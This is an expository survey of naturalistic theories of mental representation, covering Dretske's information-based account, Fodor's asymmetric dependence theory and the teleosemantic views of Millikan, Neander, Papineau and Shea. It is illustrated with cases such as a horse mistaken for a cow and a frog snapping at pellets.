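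The usual remedy is redundancy. Smith's check code could detect some errors but not locate them, while extra copies also let a receiver correct errors. Suppose each messenger sends several copies, each with an independent 0.1 chance of a flip, and the next messenger takes a majority vote and sends on the same number of copies of the result. With three copies, the vote is wrong only if at least two have flipped, so the error at each link falls from 0.1 to 0.028. The table shows how many bits survive.

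| Links | One copy | Three copies | Eleven copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

The voting has to happen along the way. If eleven separate lines of ten messengers each carried one copy, and someone took a single vote at the end, only about 0.06 bits would survive, because each copy would be nearly random by then. Under the inequality, a vote at the end can't recover information the chain has already lost.

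Repetition also uses more signals than necessary. Shannon proved that, for long messages, well-designed codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes while using about 1.9 signals per bit on a link this noisy. Whether information survives therefore depends on the noise at each step and how much of it is corrected before it accumulates, rather than on distance itself. This is why a carefully copied text can outlast a rumour by centuries. Information can also survive the weakening of a physical influence, provided that something renews the signal while it is still readable.

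Dretske thought that having concepts requires discarding some information. In the chapter reprinted as *Sensation and Perception* (Dretske 1981), he imagines a speedometer with 100 equally likely readings, which carries about 6.6 bits about a car's speed. The speedometer drives a device that sounds one of four tones to prompt a learner to change gear. The third tone sounds for any speed from 25 to 49 miles an hour and carries only 2 bits. The device treats 32 and 43 as the same kind of case because it discards the difference between them. Similarly, a child learning to recognise daffodils already gets enough information from her eyes and has to learn which of it to ignore.

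### The learning period

If a state carries the information that *s* is *F*, then *s* is *F*. Dretske accepts that there is no false information. But beliefs can be false, so a belief's content can't simply be the information it carries at the time.

He compares beliefs to the symbols on a map. A patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers use ink of that type to carry information about water, but a careless mapmaker can print a patch where there is none. In the brain, learning takes the place of convention. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her, until some inner structure responds to the information that a thing is a bird, and this training fixes the structure's content. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry different information, and she has a false belief.

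This requires a sharp difference between the learning period and the time after it. During learning, the signals must be good enough for the structure to carry the right information every time. Afterwards, poorer signals can trigger the structure, which makes error possible.

*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor, 1984) argues that the reply fails. There is no principled moment at which a child stops learning a word and starts using it in earnest. A worse problem is that Dretske requires lawful connections, which cover what *would* happen as well as what does. Even if nobody showed the child a distant aeroplane during her lessons, one would have triggered the structure then, just as it does now. So even during training, the structure was lawfully connected to birds or distant aeroplanes. If so, its content is "bird or distant aeroplane", and her later remark is true.

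If aeroplanes are excluded from the content because the teacher would have corrected her, the exclusion depends on the teacher's grasp of what birds are, which is the sort of grasp the theory was supposed to explain. This defence also doesn't cover animals that learn alone. Slater also concludes, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible.

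### Recruited for what it indicates

Dretske's later work relied more heavily on functions. Feser (2010) explains the change with a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody is there. As a natural sign, the ring doesn't mean that someone is pressing the button, because this bell can ring when nobody is. We still call it a false alarm, since the bell's function is to signal visitors. We gave the bell that function, but a theory of minds needs functions that nobody assigned. Evolution may supply some, as in Dretske's example of bacteria that steer by magnetism, but *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives the main role to individual learning.

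The philosopher Stephen Stich summarises the idea using an inner state *C*, a movement *M* and an external condition *F*. At first *C* indicates *F* but has no influence on *M*. Through conditioning, *C* comes to cause *M* because it indicates *F*. Indicating *F* is now *C*'s function, and *C* is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

Suppose a rat receives food for pressing a lever, but only when a lamp is on. One of its brain states occurs when the lamp is on. Because presses made during that state earn food, the state gradually comes to trigger pressing. If a reflection later sets off the state while the lamp is off, the rat presses but gets no food, and the state misrepresents the lamp as being on. Fodor could again point out that a reflection would have set off the state during training. Dretske now has a better answer. Pressing at reflections would have earned no food, so responding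 to reflections is no part of why the state came to trigger pressing.

The revision was also meant to answer the worry behind Dretske's example of the soprano, that content has no causal role. He accepts that the electrical properties of the rat's state, rather than its content, explain why its paw goes down at a particular moment. But they don't explain why a state of that kind is connected to the paw. Training connected it because it indicated the lamp, and would not have done so if it had indicated something unrelated to food. Dretske identifies behaviour with the whole process of *C*'s causing *M*, so in his view explaining the connection explains the behaviour. Lalor (1997) objects in *It Is What You Think* that this lets meaning explain general patterns but not particular acts. The objection will seem fair to anyone who thinks that what a man believes about a fire makes him head for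 the door. Still, Dretske has given content a real explanatory role that the meaning of the soprano's words lacks, since high notes don't break glass because of any history of people understanding the words.

Dretske still understood "indicates" strictly, which leaves a difficulty. Learning reinforces useful states, and an unreliable state can be very useful. If fleeing uses one unit of an animal's energy and failing to flee from a predator does harm equivalent to losing 100 units, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. A state that triggers flight could then be wrong 95 times in 100 and still be worth having. It would never have indicated a predator in Dretske's sense, although we would naturally say that it represents one. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails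 to produce representation, but that parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

### Dropping the demand for certainty

Several later theories keep the idea of information but drop the requirement that the probability be 1. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián examine three of them, by Chris Eliasmith, Marius Usher and Robert Rupert. In Usher's theory, a state *R* represents *S* if *S* is more likely to produce *R* than any rival cause is, and if *R* makes *S* more probable than any rival state does. Dogs, wolves and fat cats may all trigger a "dog" state, but dogs are the most likely to do so. A "mammal" state may also respond to dogs, but it is a poorer sign that a dog is present.

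This allows for frequent error. Artiga and Sebastián discuss the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose bees trigger a bird's alarm state in 70 per cent of encounters and droneflies in 60 per cent, and the bird meets nine droneflies for every bee. If no other state of the bird is a better sign of bees, the alarm means "bee" on Usher's theory, even though about 89 per cent of alarms are false. The theories also resemble how neuroscientists often work out what a cell represents, by finding the stimulus that excites it most.

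The two percentages could be reversed, however, if bees evolved to look less like their mimics, so that droneflies triggered the alarm more reliably than bees did. Usher's theory would then imply that the alarm means "dronefly". Artiga and Sebastián point out that this would make the bird's behaviour baffling, because the bird avoids droneflies even though they are food.

These theories also tend to pick out causes that are too close. The tenth messenger's report shares 0.01 bits with the original answer but 0.53 bits with the ninth messenger's report, so a theory on which a message is about whatever it shares the most information with would make the tenth report about the ninth. The data-processing inequality guarantees that, in a simple chain, a nearer stage shares at least as much information with the message as a farther one does. Artiga and Sebastián make a similar point about a brain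 area that responds to faces, whose activity will normally depend more closely on earlier activity in the visual system than on any face.

*How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (Heemskerk, 2025) keeps the rule that a state represents whatever shares the most information with it, but limits the candidates to things in the environment that could help explain one of the creature's abilities. This excludes earlier brain states. The creature's abilities, rather than the quantity of information, then determine whether the state represents a face or the light coming from it.

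Usher's theory also has trouble with redundancy. If an animal tracks a moving object by both sight and hearing, both resulting states should be able to represent the object's path, but on the theory only the more reliable one does. Redundancy protects information from noise, so it would be strange if the duplicate represented nothing.

Artiga and Sebastián's last objection is that information is everywhere. Tree rings carry information about summers, and puddles about rain, so a rule for choosing among contents doesn't explain why a brain state has content and a puddle doesn't. In *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, Martínez tries to answer this with more information theory. He models a world containing two kinds of thing, each with five properties that usually occur together. Two bits, one for the presence of each kind, recover most of the detail about all ten properties,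 and further bits add much less. A coin toss has no such point of diminishing returns. Martínez proposes that a signal is a representation when it belongs to a method of compression close to one of these points.

This would exclude the puddle, which is not part of any scheme for encoding and decoding. But finding such a point requires measuring how bad each mistake is. Martínez counts every wrong property equally, whereas for the bird, mistaking a bee for a dronefly is much worse than the reverse. How serious a mistake is depends on what the creature needs, and Martínez expects biological functions to have a place in a complete theory.

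## A horse mistaken for a cow: asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor thought that a causal theory could allow for error without appealing to a creature's needs. He had once defended an account based on functions but later rejected it, as Cohen reports in *Information and Content*. He introduced its replacement in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and developed it most fully in *A Theory of Content* (1990). The new account uses the way some of a state's causal links depend on others. A horse on a dark night can make someone think "cow", but only because cows make people think "cow". Fodor proposed that a thought is about the cause on which all its other causes depend in this way.

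### The conditions

The theory covers symbols in the language of thought, a system of inner symbols that, in Fodor's view, the brain combines into thoughts much as speakers combine words into sentences. Philosophers often write these symbols in capitals, so COW is the inner symbol that we would like to mean "cow". A token is a single occurrence of a symbol. In the 1990 version, as Cohen sets it out, COW means "cow" if three conditions hold:

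1. It is a law that cows cause COW tokens.
2. Cows have actually caused some COW tokens.
3. If things of any other kind, by virtue of being of that kind, actually cause COW tokens, then their doing so depends asymmetrically on cows' doing so.

One link depends asymmetrically on another if it would fail without the other, while the other would hold without it. For horses and cows, this amounts to two claims:

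- If cows did not cause COW tokens, horses would not cause them either.
- If horses did not cause COW tokens, cows still would.

Hilary Putnam, a critic of the theory, explains in *A Theory of Reference* that Fodor means the kind of law geologists use, which holds only when other things are equal, so a cow standing unseen in a dark barn does not violate it.

The dependence is between a symbol's current causal links, regardless of the order in which someone learned them. Cohen imagines a person who learned about aardvarks entirely from pictures. Aardvarks would not trigger her symbol today if pictures had not done so first, which might suggest that the symbol means "aardvark picture". Fodor answers that once she has the symbol, pictures trigger it only because aardvarks do.

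### A dark night

Suppose a farmer walks past a field on a dark night, sees a horse and thinks there is a cow in the field. This is the disjunction problem again, because both horses and cows can cause the thought. Fodor's test is to remove each of these causal links in turn and ask whether the other would remain.

If horses stopped triggering COW, perhaps because the farmer's night vision improved, she would still recognise cows. If cows stopped triggering COW, perhaps because her brain had attached the symbol to trees instead, a horse that looked like a cow in the dark would not trigger it either. The horse link therefore depends on the cow link, but not the reverse, so COW means "cow" and the farmer has made a mistake. The theory needs no learning period, so it allows a child to make mistakes even in her first lesson.

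Philosophers often assess claims about what would happen by considering possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. They look at the worlds most like ours in which the supposition is true. Putnam's example is the claim that a lump of sugar would have dissolved if he had put it in his coffee. Worlds with different laws of physics, where the sugar might not dissolve, are too remote to count against the claim. For Fodor, the question is whether horses still trigger COW in the nearest worlds where cows don't.

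Whether the horse link breaks along with the cow link depends on how the cow link fails. Suppose the farmer's brain is unchanged, but cows look like ostriches. Cows no longer trigger COW, but a horse in the dark still does, because it looks the same as before. The horse link survives, so COW fails the test for meaning "cow". Fodor therefore has to count worlds where the farmer is different as closer to the actual world than worlds where cows are different. That seems reasonable here, since changing how one symbol is wired in one brain is a smaller change than changing how a whole species looks. But his conditions don't include this ranking, and he needs it again to answer other objections.

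### Milk, and thinking about what is absent

Most thoughts about cows involve no mistake about what is in view. A glass of milk may remind someone that cows need milking every day without her mistaking the milk for a cow. Fodor calls a symbol's meaning "robust" because it stays the same whatever triggers the symbol.

He can treat the milk much as he treats the horse. Milk triggers COW because the drinker associates milk with cows. If milk had never reminded her of them, she could still recognise a cow in a field. But if COW had no connection with cows, milk apparently wouldn't trigger it. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, points out that one kind of thing can also be linked to several symbols, as when a cow triggers both COW and MILK. The same test suggests that cows trigger MILK only because milk does.

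Robustness allows Fodor's theory to cover thoughts about absent things. The laws apply to a type of symbol, so a particular token need not have a cow in its recent history. A sailor in a submarine can think about cows because cows would trigger symbols of the type she is using if she met them in suitable conditions. Smith's sunflower stays aligned with the sun by continuing a movement that began in contact with it, but the sailor's thought need not continue a process that began in any particular encounter with a cow.

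The theory is less helpful in explaining thoughts about individuals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, laws connect properties, and no law connects a symbol with one particular thing. Fodor's conditions might explain how the sailor thinks about cows in general, but not how a farmer thinks about the cow that escaped last night or how a historian thinks about a particular Pharaoh.

### Unicorns

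Fodor pointed out in his 1984 paper that something merely possible can't cause a symbol, although a picture can resemble it. His later theory avoids this problem by relying on laws, which can hold even if nothing has the properties they concern. For example, there can be laws about how an element would decay even if nobody ever makes any of it. Similarly, it could be a law that unicorns cause UNICORN tokens, even though there are no unicorns. A horse with a false horn would then trigger the symbol only because it looks like a unicorn.

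This conflicts with the second condition, since no unicorn has ever caused anything. Dropping that condition would let WATER also mean some look-alike liquid on a planet that nobody has visited. Fodor can reply that his conditions are meant to be sufficient for meaning, not necessary, so UNICORN may get its meaning in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this reply ad hoc and suggests that UNICORN might instead be a compound of simpler symbols for a horse, a horn and the relation between them.

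Putnam tests a similar proposal with an invented word, "superbillionaire", for anyone worth at least a hundred billion dollars. Suppose the few people who qualify hide their wealth and never use the word. No superbillionaire causes anyone to use it, yet it refers to them. Fodor could exempt words that have definitions, but Putnam objects that we can't know which words have definitions until we have interpreted the language. Fodor might answer that the structure of inner symbols determines which words have definitions, but this would work only if the brain builds such concepts out of parts.

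Putnam's other example is "witch". He doubts that real magic is a coherent idea, because if spells regularly worked in some world, they would be part of that world's laws. If no possible world contains witches, there is no truth about what witches would cause. Fodor's use of laws therefore extends only to things that could have existed.

### The pattern on the retina

Fodor's theory must also rule out that COW means the patterns of stimulation at the farmer's senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia starts with the unrealistic assumption that there is just one such pattern. If that pattern stopped triggering COW, cows couldn't trigger COW either. But if cows stopped triggering COW because their appearance changed, the pattern would still trigger it. The link from cows to COW would then depend asymmetrically on the link from the pattern to COW, so the theory would imply that COW means the pattern.

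Many patterns can trigger COW, including a black-and-white flank, a dark outline and a moo. If one stopped doing so, cows could still trigger COW through the others, so there is no single pattern on which everything else depends. A critic can still propose, as Ryder did against Dretske, that COW means "any pattern on the list". Fodor replies that the list has no end, because a hoofprint or a note on the barn door can also lead to COW, given suitable beliefs. He denies that such an open-ended assortment is a property that could figure in a law. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, dispute his reasons for excluding proximal stimuli.

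Even if the reply prevents COW from meaning a list of patterns, it does not show that COW means "cow". The third condition also requires each pattern's link to COW to depend on the cow link. If cows looked like ostriches, they would no longer trigger COW, but the old patterns still would, so the pattern links would not depend on the cow link. If the farmer's brain had attached COW to trees instead, the cow link and the pattern links would all fail. Fodor therefore again needs changes in the thinker to count as nearer to actuality than changes in cows.

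With that ranking, a creature can meet Fodor's conditions if it has many ways of detecting cows, but not if it has only one. With only one, any inner change that disconnected cows from the symbol would also disconnect the pattern, and vice versa, so neither link would be more basic. The theory therefore works better for people than for very simple animals.

### Electrodes and allergies

Aizawa and Adams argue in *"X" means X* that Fodor's conditions are too strong, because some symbols that clearly have meaning fail them, and too weak, because some states that mean nothing meet them.

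The possibility of stimulating the brain with electrodes suggests that the conditions are too strong. If a COW token is some activity in nerve cells, a well-placed electrode could produce it whether or not cows could. The electrode link would not depend on the cow link, so COW would fail the third condition. As Fodor words it, the condition covers only things that *actually* cause COW tokens, which partly answers the objection because most people have no electrodes in their brains. But if a surgeon stimulated the right cells in a patient, her COW symbol would no longer meet the conditions, although she could presumably still think about cows. Fodor could exclude causes that bypass perception and thought, but only if he could say what counts as bypassing them without mentioning meaning.

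*Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* (1998) makes the opposite complaint, that asymmetric dependence also occurs where there is no meaning. Birch pollen allergy may be an example. People who have it often get an itchy mouth from raw apples, because antibodies against a birch protein also bind to a similar protein in apples. If the antibodies bind the apple protein less tightly, a change that stopped them from binding the birch protein would probably stop them from binding the apple protein too, while a smaller change might affect only the apple protein. If Fodor's conditions applied to antibodies, their reaction would mean "birch pollen", and a reaction to an apple would be an error.

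Fodor can reply that antibodies are not symbols in a language of thought. This is a fair defence, since a theory of what symbols mean need not also explain what makes something a symbol. But the reply means that asymmetric dependence alone cannot separate states that represent from states that don't, so Fodor also needs an independent account of inner symbols.

### Elms, jade and parts of cows

Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they can still wonder whether elms are dying out. For them, beeches trigger the ELM symbol as readily as elms do, so it is not obvious why the symbol means "elm".

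Fodor took up this problem in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), which Brook and Stainton (1997) describe in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* as an attempt to reconcile the computational model of the mind with the view that content consists only of causal or lawful relations to the world. Fodor compares relying on an expert to using an instrument. Litmus paper lets someone respond to acids she could not otherwise detect, and a botanist can let her respond to elms. If she had a botanist check every tree, elms would still trigger ELM but beeches would not, so the link from beeches to ELM would be the dependent one.

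This reply works only if some expert can tell the two kinds apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers jadeite and nephrite, two minerals called jade, at a time when nobody could distinguish them. If jadeite had not triggered the symbol, nephrite would not have either, and vice versa. The dependence is symmetrical, so the symbol cannot mean either mineral. The encyclopedia argues that the symbol cannot mean "jade" either, because its link with jade would fail if its link with either mineral did.

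A defender could appeal to worlds with better chemistry, where people might reserve the symbol for one mineral. But that would depend on whether they had meant to pick out a single kind of stuff, and that intention is already about something. In fact, people went on calling both minerals jade. Fodor's appeal to experts is a reasonable answer for elms, but he has no equally good answer for kinds that nobody can distinguish.

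Some candidates are even harder to separate. Cohen points out that no possible world has cows without undetached cow parts, such as a leg still joined to the animal, or the parts without the cows, so no test that removes one link and keeps the other can decide between them. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan raises the same problem for informational and teleological theories generally. Fodor's 1994 response to the problem appeals to the inferences that a thinker makes with a symbol. If this works, content no longer depends only on a symbol's links with the world.

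### Where does the dependence come from?

Putnam suspects that Fodor relies on the meanings he wants to explain. Both real soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier". Fodor's theory requires that soldiers would still have this effect if impostors did not. But the nearest possible worlds where impostors don't have it may well be ones where the word means something else, and in those worlds soldiers don't have it either. Fodor could appeal to worlds where people always recognize impostors, but Putnam thinks these are extremely remote. If Fodor instead picks out the relevant worlds by what the word refers to in them, he assumes what he set out to explain.

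We may also use our knowledge of what COW means to work out which links depend on which. That alone is no objection, since people often learn about causes from their effects. There would be a much more serious problem if the links depended on one another *because of* what COW means. In their Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Adams and Aizawa ask why one animal should be able to produce a certain pattern of brain activity only because another can. For the farmer's horse, the natural answer is that COW means "cow" and the horse looks like one, but this derives the dependence from the meaning.

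The farmer's visual system responds to a certain range of shapes, cows usually have those shapes, and a horse in the dark comes close enough. Without appealing to meaning, this explains why the horse link depends on a certain appearance, but it doesn't explain why the link depends on cows.

Mark Greenberg's *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* also weakens the milk example. It argues that the laws connecting things to a symbol depend on partly different mechanisms, so the supposedly basic link can fail while others survive. Suppose brain damage leaves the milk drinker unable to recognise cows by any of her senses but spares her memory. Cows no longer trigger COW, but milk still does, through the old association between MILK and COW, and she is still thinking about cows.

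Cohen reports that Fodor elsewhere limited the theory to "labelling" uses of a symbol, such as "that is an aardvark", not uses such as "an aardvark is a beautiful animal". This restriction would exclude cases where milk triggers COW. But then asymmetric dependence does not explain why COW keeps its meaning in those cases, and the excluded uses include most thinking about absent things. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, likewise conclude that asymmetric dependence is not a general solution to robustness.

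Another difficulty is that Fodor's laws hold only "other things being equal". Cohen observes that aardvarks won't trigger AARDVARK in someone looking through a microscope, whereas a paramecium, a single-celled organism, will trigger PARAMECIUM only in someone who is looking through one. The right conditions depend on what the symbol means, so specifying them seems to require already knowing its meaning. Fodor can answer that geologists use such laws without listing every condition, but that helps him only if something other than meaning determines which conditions are relevant.

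Fodor sometimes suggests that nothing more basic explains the dependence between laws. This avoids the circle, but as Cohen says, it also makes proposed counterexamples even harder to assess. Fodor also argues that he only has to show how a symbol *could* have content in a physical world, not that human symbols get their content this way. If his conditions are sufficient, that would answer anyone who thinks naturalism about content is impossible. Greenberg objects that we must still ask whether the required dependence holds in actual thinkers, and he argues that in general it does not.

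The cow link might be basic because the farmer's recognition system developed to respond to cows. That would explain why giving the same response to a horse is a mistake. But the explanation would rely on functions, which Fodor had hoped to do without.

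## A frog that snaps at pellets: content from biological function

Other philosophers appealed to the biological functions that Fodor wanted to avoid, and for some forty years they have argued about one signal in a frog's visual system. A frog flicks its tongue at a small lead pellet as readily as at a fly. The same signal triggers the tongue in both cases, so whether the frog is mistaken about the pellet depends on what the signal represents.

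### What triggers the tongue

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the optic nerves of frogs. They placed each frog with one eye facing the inside of a grey metal hemisphere and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects across the inner surface. Different types of fibre responded to different features of the scene, and one type fired most when a dark object, smaller than the patch of the visual field that the fibre covered, entered the patch and moved about in it. These fibres did not respond to a change in the general lighting or to a long straight edge. The researchers also lined the hemisphere with a colour photograph of grass and flowers. Moving the whole photograph had no effect on the fibres, but moving a fly-sized object across it made them fire. Lettvin and colleagues considered calling them "bug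 perceivers".

Jörg-Peter Ewert began experimenting on common toads in the 1960s. He put a toad in a glass container, moved black cardboard shapes around it at a constant speed, and counted how often it turned towards them. A thin strip moving lengthwise, as a worm crawls, attracted more turns as he made it longer, up to a limit. The same strip moving broadside, which Ewert called the "anti-worm", attracted fewer turns the longer it was, until the toad ignored it. The strips had the same size, colour and speed, so the toad must have been responding to the strip's orientation relative to the direction it moved.

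Ewert and his colleagues then looked for cells that made the same distinction. They found them in the optic tectum, a midbrain area that receives fibres from the retina. T5.2 cells there fired most for worm-like strips, less for squares and least for anti-worms. The retinal fibres did not make the distinction. Damage to part of the thalamus, a nearby region, removed the toads' selectivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with such damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

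Philosophers usually merge these animals into a single "frog", whose signal occurs when something small, dark and moving passes within reach.

### What a thing is for

The recordings show what triggers the signal and what it causes, but they fit several accounts of its content equally well. Teleosemanticists try to choose among these accounts by asking what parts of the frog are for.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals with hearts survived and reproduced because their hearts pumped, and the noise made no difference, so the heart's function is to pump. Jacob's *Millikan’s Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* (2015) defines a trait's function, on this view, as the effect that explains why past examples of the trait kept being reproduced. This effect is called the trait's selected function, and nobody has to intend it, so the notion suits a project that cannot take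 anyone's purposes for granted.

Larry Wright had proposed a looser definition in the 1970s. He suggested that the function of *X* is *Z* if *Z* results from *X*'s being there and *X* is there because it does *Z*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample that he later conceded. A man grips a live electric pole, and the current running through him prevents him from letting go. His grip conducts electricity and persists because it does, so it meets Wright's definition, but conducting electricity is not its function. Karen Neander's 1991 definition for physiology avoids the problem by requiring natural selection. An organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused selection to favour the genes for the organ.

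An organ's function depends on what that kind of organ did in ancestors, so a particular organ can have a function it can't perform. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we call it defective. A trait also doesn't have to succeed often to have a function. Very few sperm reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise one. Dretske's strict notion of indication had trouble with an alarm that is wrong 95 times in 100 and still worth having. An account based on selection can accommodate that alarm, because its rare successes can be valuable enough to keep it in the population.

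A trait can also lose a function. Selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are malfunctioning because they can't be used to fly. Some philosophers therefore hold that a trait's function depends only on recent selection, including selection that maintains the trait by removing harmful mutations.

When teleosemanticists say that a signal is "supposed" to occur in certain conditions, they mean only that it has this sort of history, which implies no duty. They hope to explain truth and falsehood with the same kind of fact that distinguishes a working gland from a defective one.

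### Millikan: what the tongue needs

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) founded the most influential version of this view. Millikan thinks that every representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it, and that evolution or learning has fitted the two to work together. In the frog, the visual system is the producer, and the machinery that launches the tongue is the consumer.

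To find the signal's content, we start with what its consumer did in the past that helped to preserve that consumer, which was to supply frogs with food. Then we ask how the signals had to match the world for the consumer to do this in the way that explains its survival. There had to be food at the place and time of the signal, so the signal means that there is food here now. When a pellet sets off the signal, the frog is in error.

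Millikan requires the match to be systematic. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover, which benefits them if there is danger at that place and time. A slap at another place or time corresponds to danger at that place and time, so one rule covers every possible slap. She treats honeybee dances, maps and sentences the same way.

On her account, the signal is not about the light or the retina. Frogs can't live on light or retinal images, so neither explains why the tongue mechanism survived.

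But frogs also needed oxygen and gravity each time they caught a fly. Some of Millikan's interpreters reply that the content includes only conditions specific to the signal, and that oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs. Richard Hall gives a more troublesome example, in which an infected fly or a nearby crow may kill the frog. Neander complained that on Millikan's theory the signal should therefore mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if something at the frog's eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. This answer looks weak because most flies are healthy, so a small dark moving shape makes it more likely that healthy food is present, not just food. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, argues that Millikan's theory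 leaves content indeterminate, despite her statements to the contrary.

Paul Pietroski invented some creatures, the kimu, to show that the contents her theory assigns can be implausible too. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill towards the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them.

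On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way. Pietroski thinks that it obviously means "red". A kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one, and if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would walk over to it. Millikan accepts this result and defends it by distinguishing what a state represents from what causes it. She says a tortoise can think that there is food over there, even though the food's nutritional value is invisible and can't act on the tortoise's eye. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. Avoiding predators certainly does more for the kimu's genes, but Pietroski disputes that it is the kimu's own reason for climbing.

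### Neander: what the eye responds to

Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. According to Collier's *Seeing Past Causes*, her theory holds that a non-conceptual state has the content *F* if and only if it has the function of being caused by *F*. Selection favoured frogs whose visual systems responded to small, dark, moving things by producing the signal. It can't have favoured a visual system for responding to nutritional value, because no frog's visual system ever did. The signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there. The pellet is all three, so the signal is accurate, though snapping at the pellet does the frog no good.

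Neander still has to explain why the content isn't the light or the retinal image, which also cause the signal. She relies on the difference between a means and an end.

1. A fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern leads to the signal. Selection favoured a visual system that responded to each of these.
2. The frog's ancestors responded to the fly *by* responding to the light. Selection therefore favoured the response to light because it was a means of responding to the small dark thing that reflected it.
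3. The reverse does not hold. Responding to small dark things was never a means of responding to light.
4. The nearer causes drop out, and the content is the small, dark, moving thing.

The content does not extend to the fly's food value, because food value has no effect on the signal. A wax fly of the same size and colour would produce the same signal.

Neander's theory has two advantages over Fodor's. First, evolution explains why one response served as a means to another, whereas Fodor's asymmetry between laws had no agreed explanation. Second, Neander's theory can pick out a distant object even for an animal with only one way of detecting it, while Fodor's seemed to need creatures with many.

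Critics have questioned whether the means-and-end rule fits with the rest of her theory, and Peter Schulte argues that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, possibly including smell. Todd Ganson raises a problem about distance. The visual system estimates distance partly from cues that correlate with it but are not caused by it. If only causes can be contents, it is hard to see how visual states based on these cues could represent distance.

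Neander's theory allows errors, though fewer than Millikan's does. When a frog with a damaged thalamus lunges at a hand, its signal is false because the hand is not small. A person who sees a grey patch as red because of the colours around it is also in error.

Neander also claims support from vision science, which normally assumes that the brain works out an object's visible features before anything that lies behind them. Ewert's results support this assumption for the toad. All his shapes were inedible, so "food" was false of every one, but the T5.2 cells and the toads still sorted them in an orderly way. We need to mention shape and direction of movement to explain that sorting, although explaining why toads have survived requires mentioning food. Neander's content seems better for the sensory cell, and Millikan's case is strongest for the mechanism that launches the tongue.

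### Papineau and Shea

David Papineau explains what beliefs are about by starting with desires. On his account, a desire is for whatever effect caused evolution or learning to favour that desire. A belief's content is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desires behind the action. If a woman who wants food goes to the fridge because of a certain belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that condition would make the trip satisfy her desire.

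She also relies on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether she can walk that far. Papineau therefore applies his rule to whole sets of beliefs, and finds the content of a single belief by comparing the different sets that contain it. Even if all her beliefs are true, she isn't guaranteed to succeed, because success also depends on gravity, oxygen and other things she may have no beliefs about.

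Wanting food leads to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients and then to survival, and selection favoured the desire because of all these effects. Papineau takes the desire's content to be the most immediate effect it has when we treat it as a basic component of the organism. This rules out the uptake of nutrients as the content, but critics doubt that it always leaves exactly one candidate.

A frog presumably has no separate beliefs and desires. Papineau's *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación* defends teleosemantics against Fodor by arguing that earlier replies overlooked the importance of belief-desire structure. For some time Papineau doubted that the states of simpler creatures have definite contents, but he has since moved closer to Millikan. His *Teleosemantics* (2016) considers monkeys that climb trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. The truth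 condition of each call is the circumstance in which the listeners' response would be appropriate to their survival.

Nicholas Shea thinks that theories of this kind explain too little. We would like to explain why a frog got its meal by saying that its signal was true. But if the signal means "food" only because food is what the tongue needs, that explanation comes close to saying that the tongue succeeded because the conditions for its success were present. In *Consumers Need Information* (2007), Shea proposed an extra condition on the input side. The signal must also carry information about food, meaning that food is more likely to be there when the signal occurs.

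Suppose prey is within reach 2 per cent of the time overall, but 90 per cent of the time when the signal occurs. The signal is then a real guide to prey, and the frog's success is no longer just lucky timing. Shea's condition restores the relation Dretske began with, but does not require a probability of 1. In her later work, Millikan also gives more weight to the input and argues that representations produced in the normal way always carry natural information about what they represent.

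### Can biology choose?

Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine which of these contents is the right one. Suppose that the flies in some pond are exactly the small, dark, moving things there. Snapping at flies would then have helped frogs just as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and we could describe the frog's function either way. If the content depends on which description we choose, biological function doesn't explain it.

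A related problem arises even if the pond contains pellets, because a trait can be selected for several effects at once. Neander gives the example of antelopes in which a change in haemoglobin increased the uptake of oxygen. This let them graze on higher ground, where the pasture was richer, so they were healthier and had more offspring. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects, so each is a candidate for its function. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small dark things, which helped the frog to catch them, and so to feed and breed.

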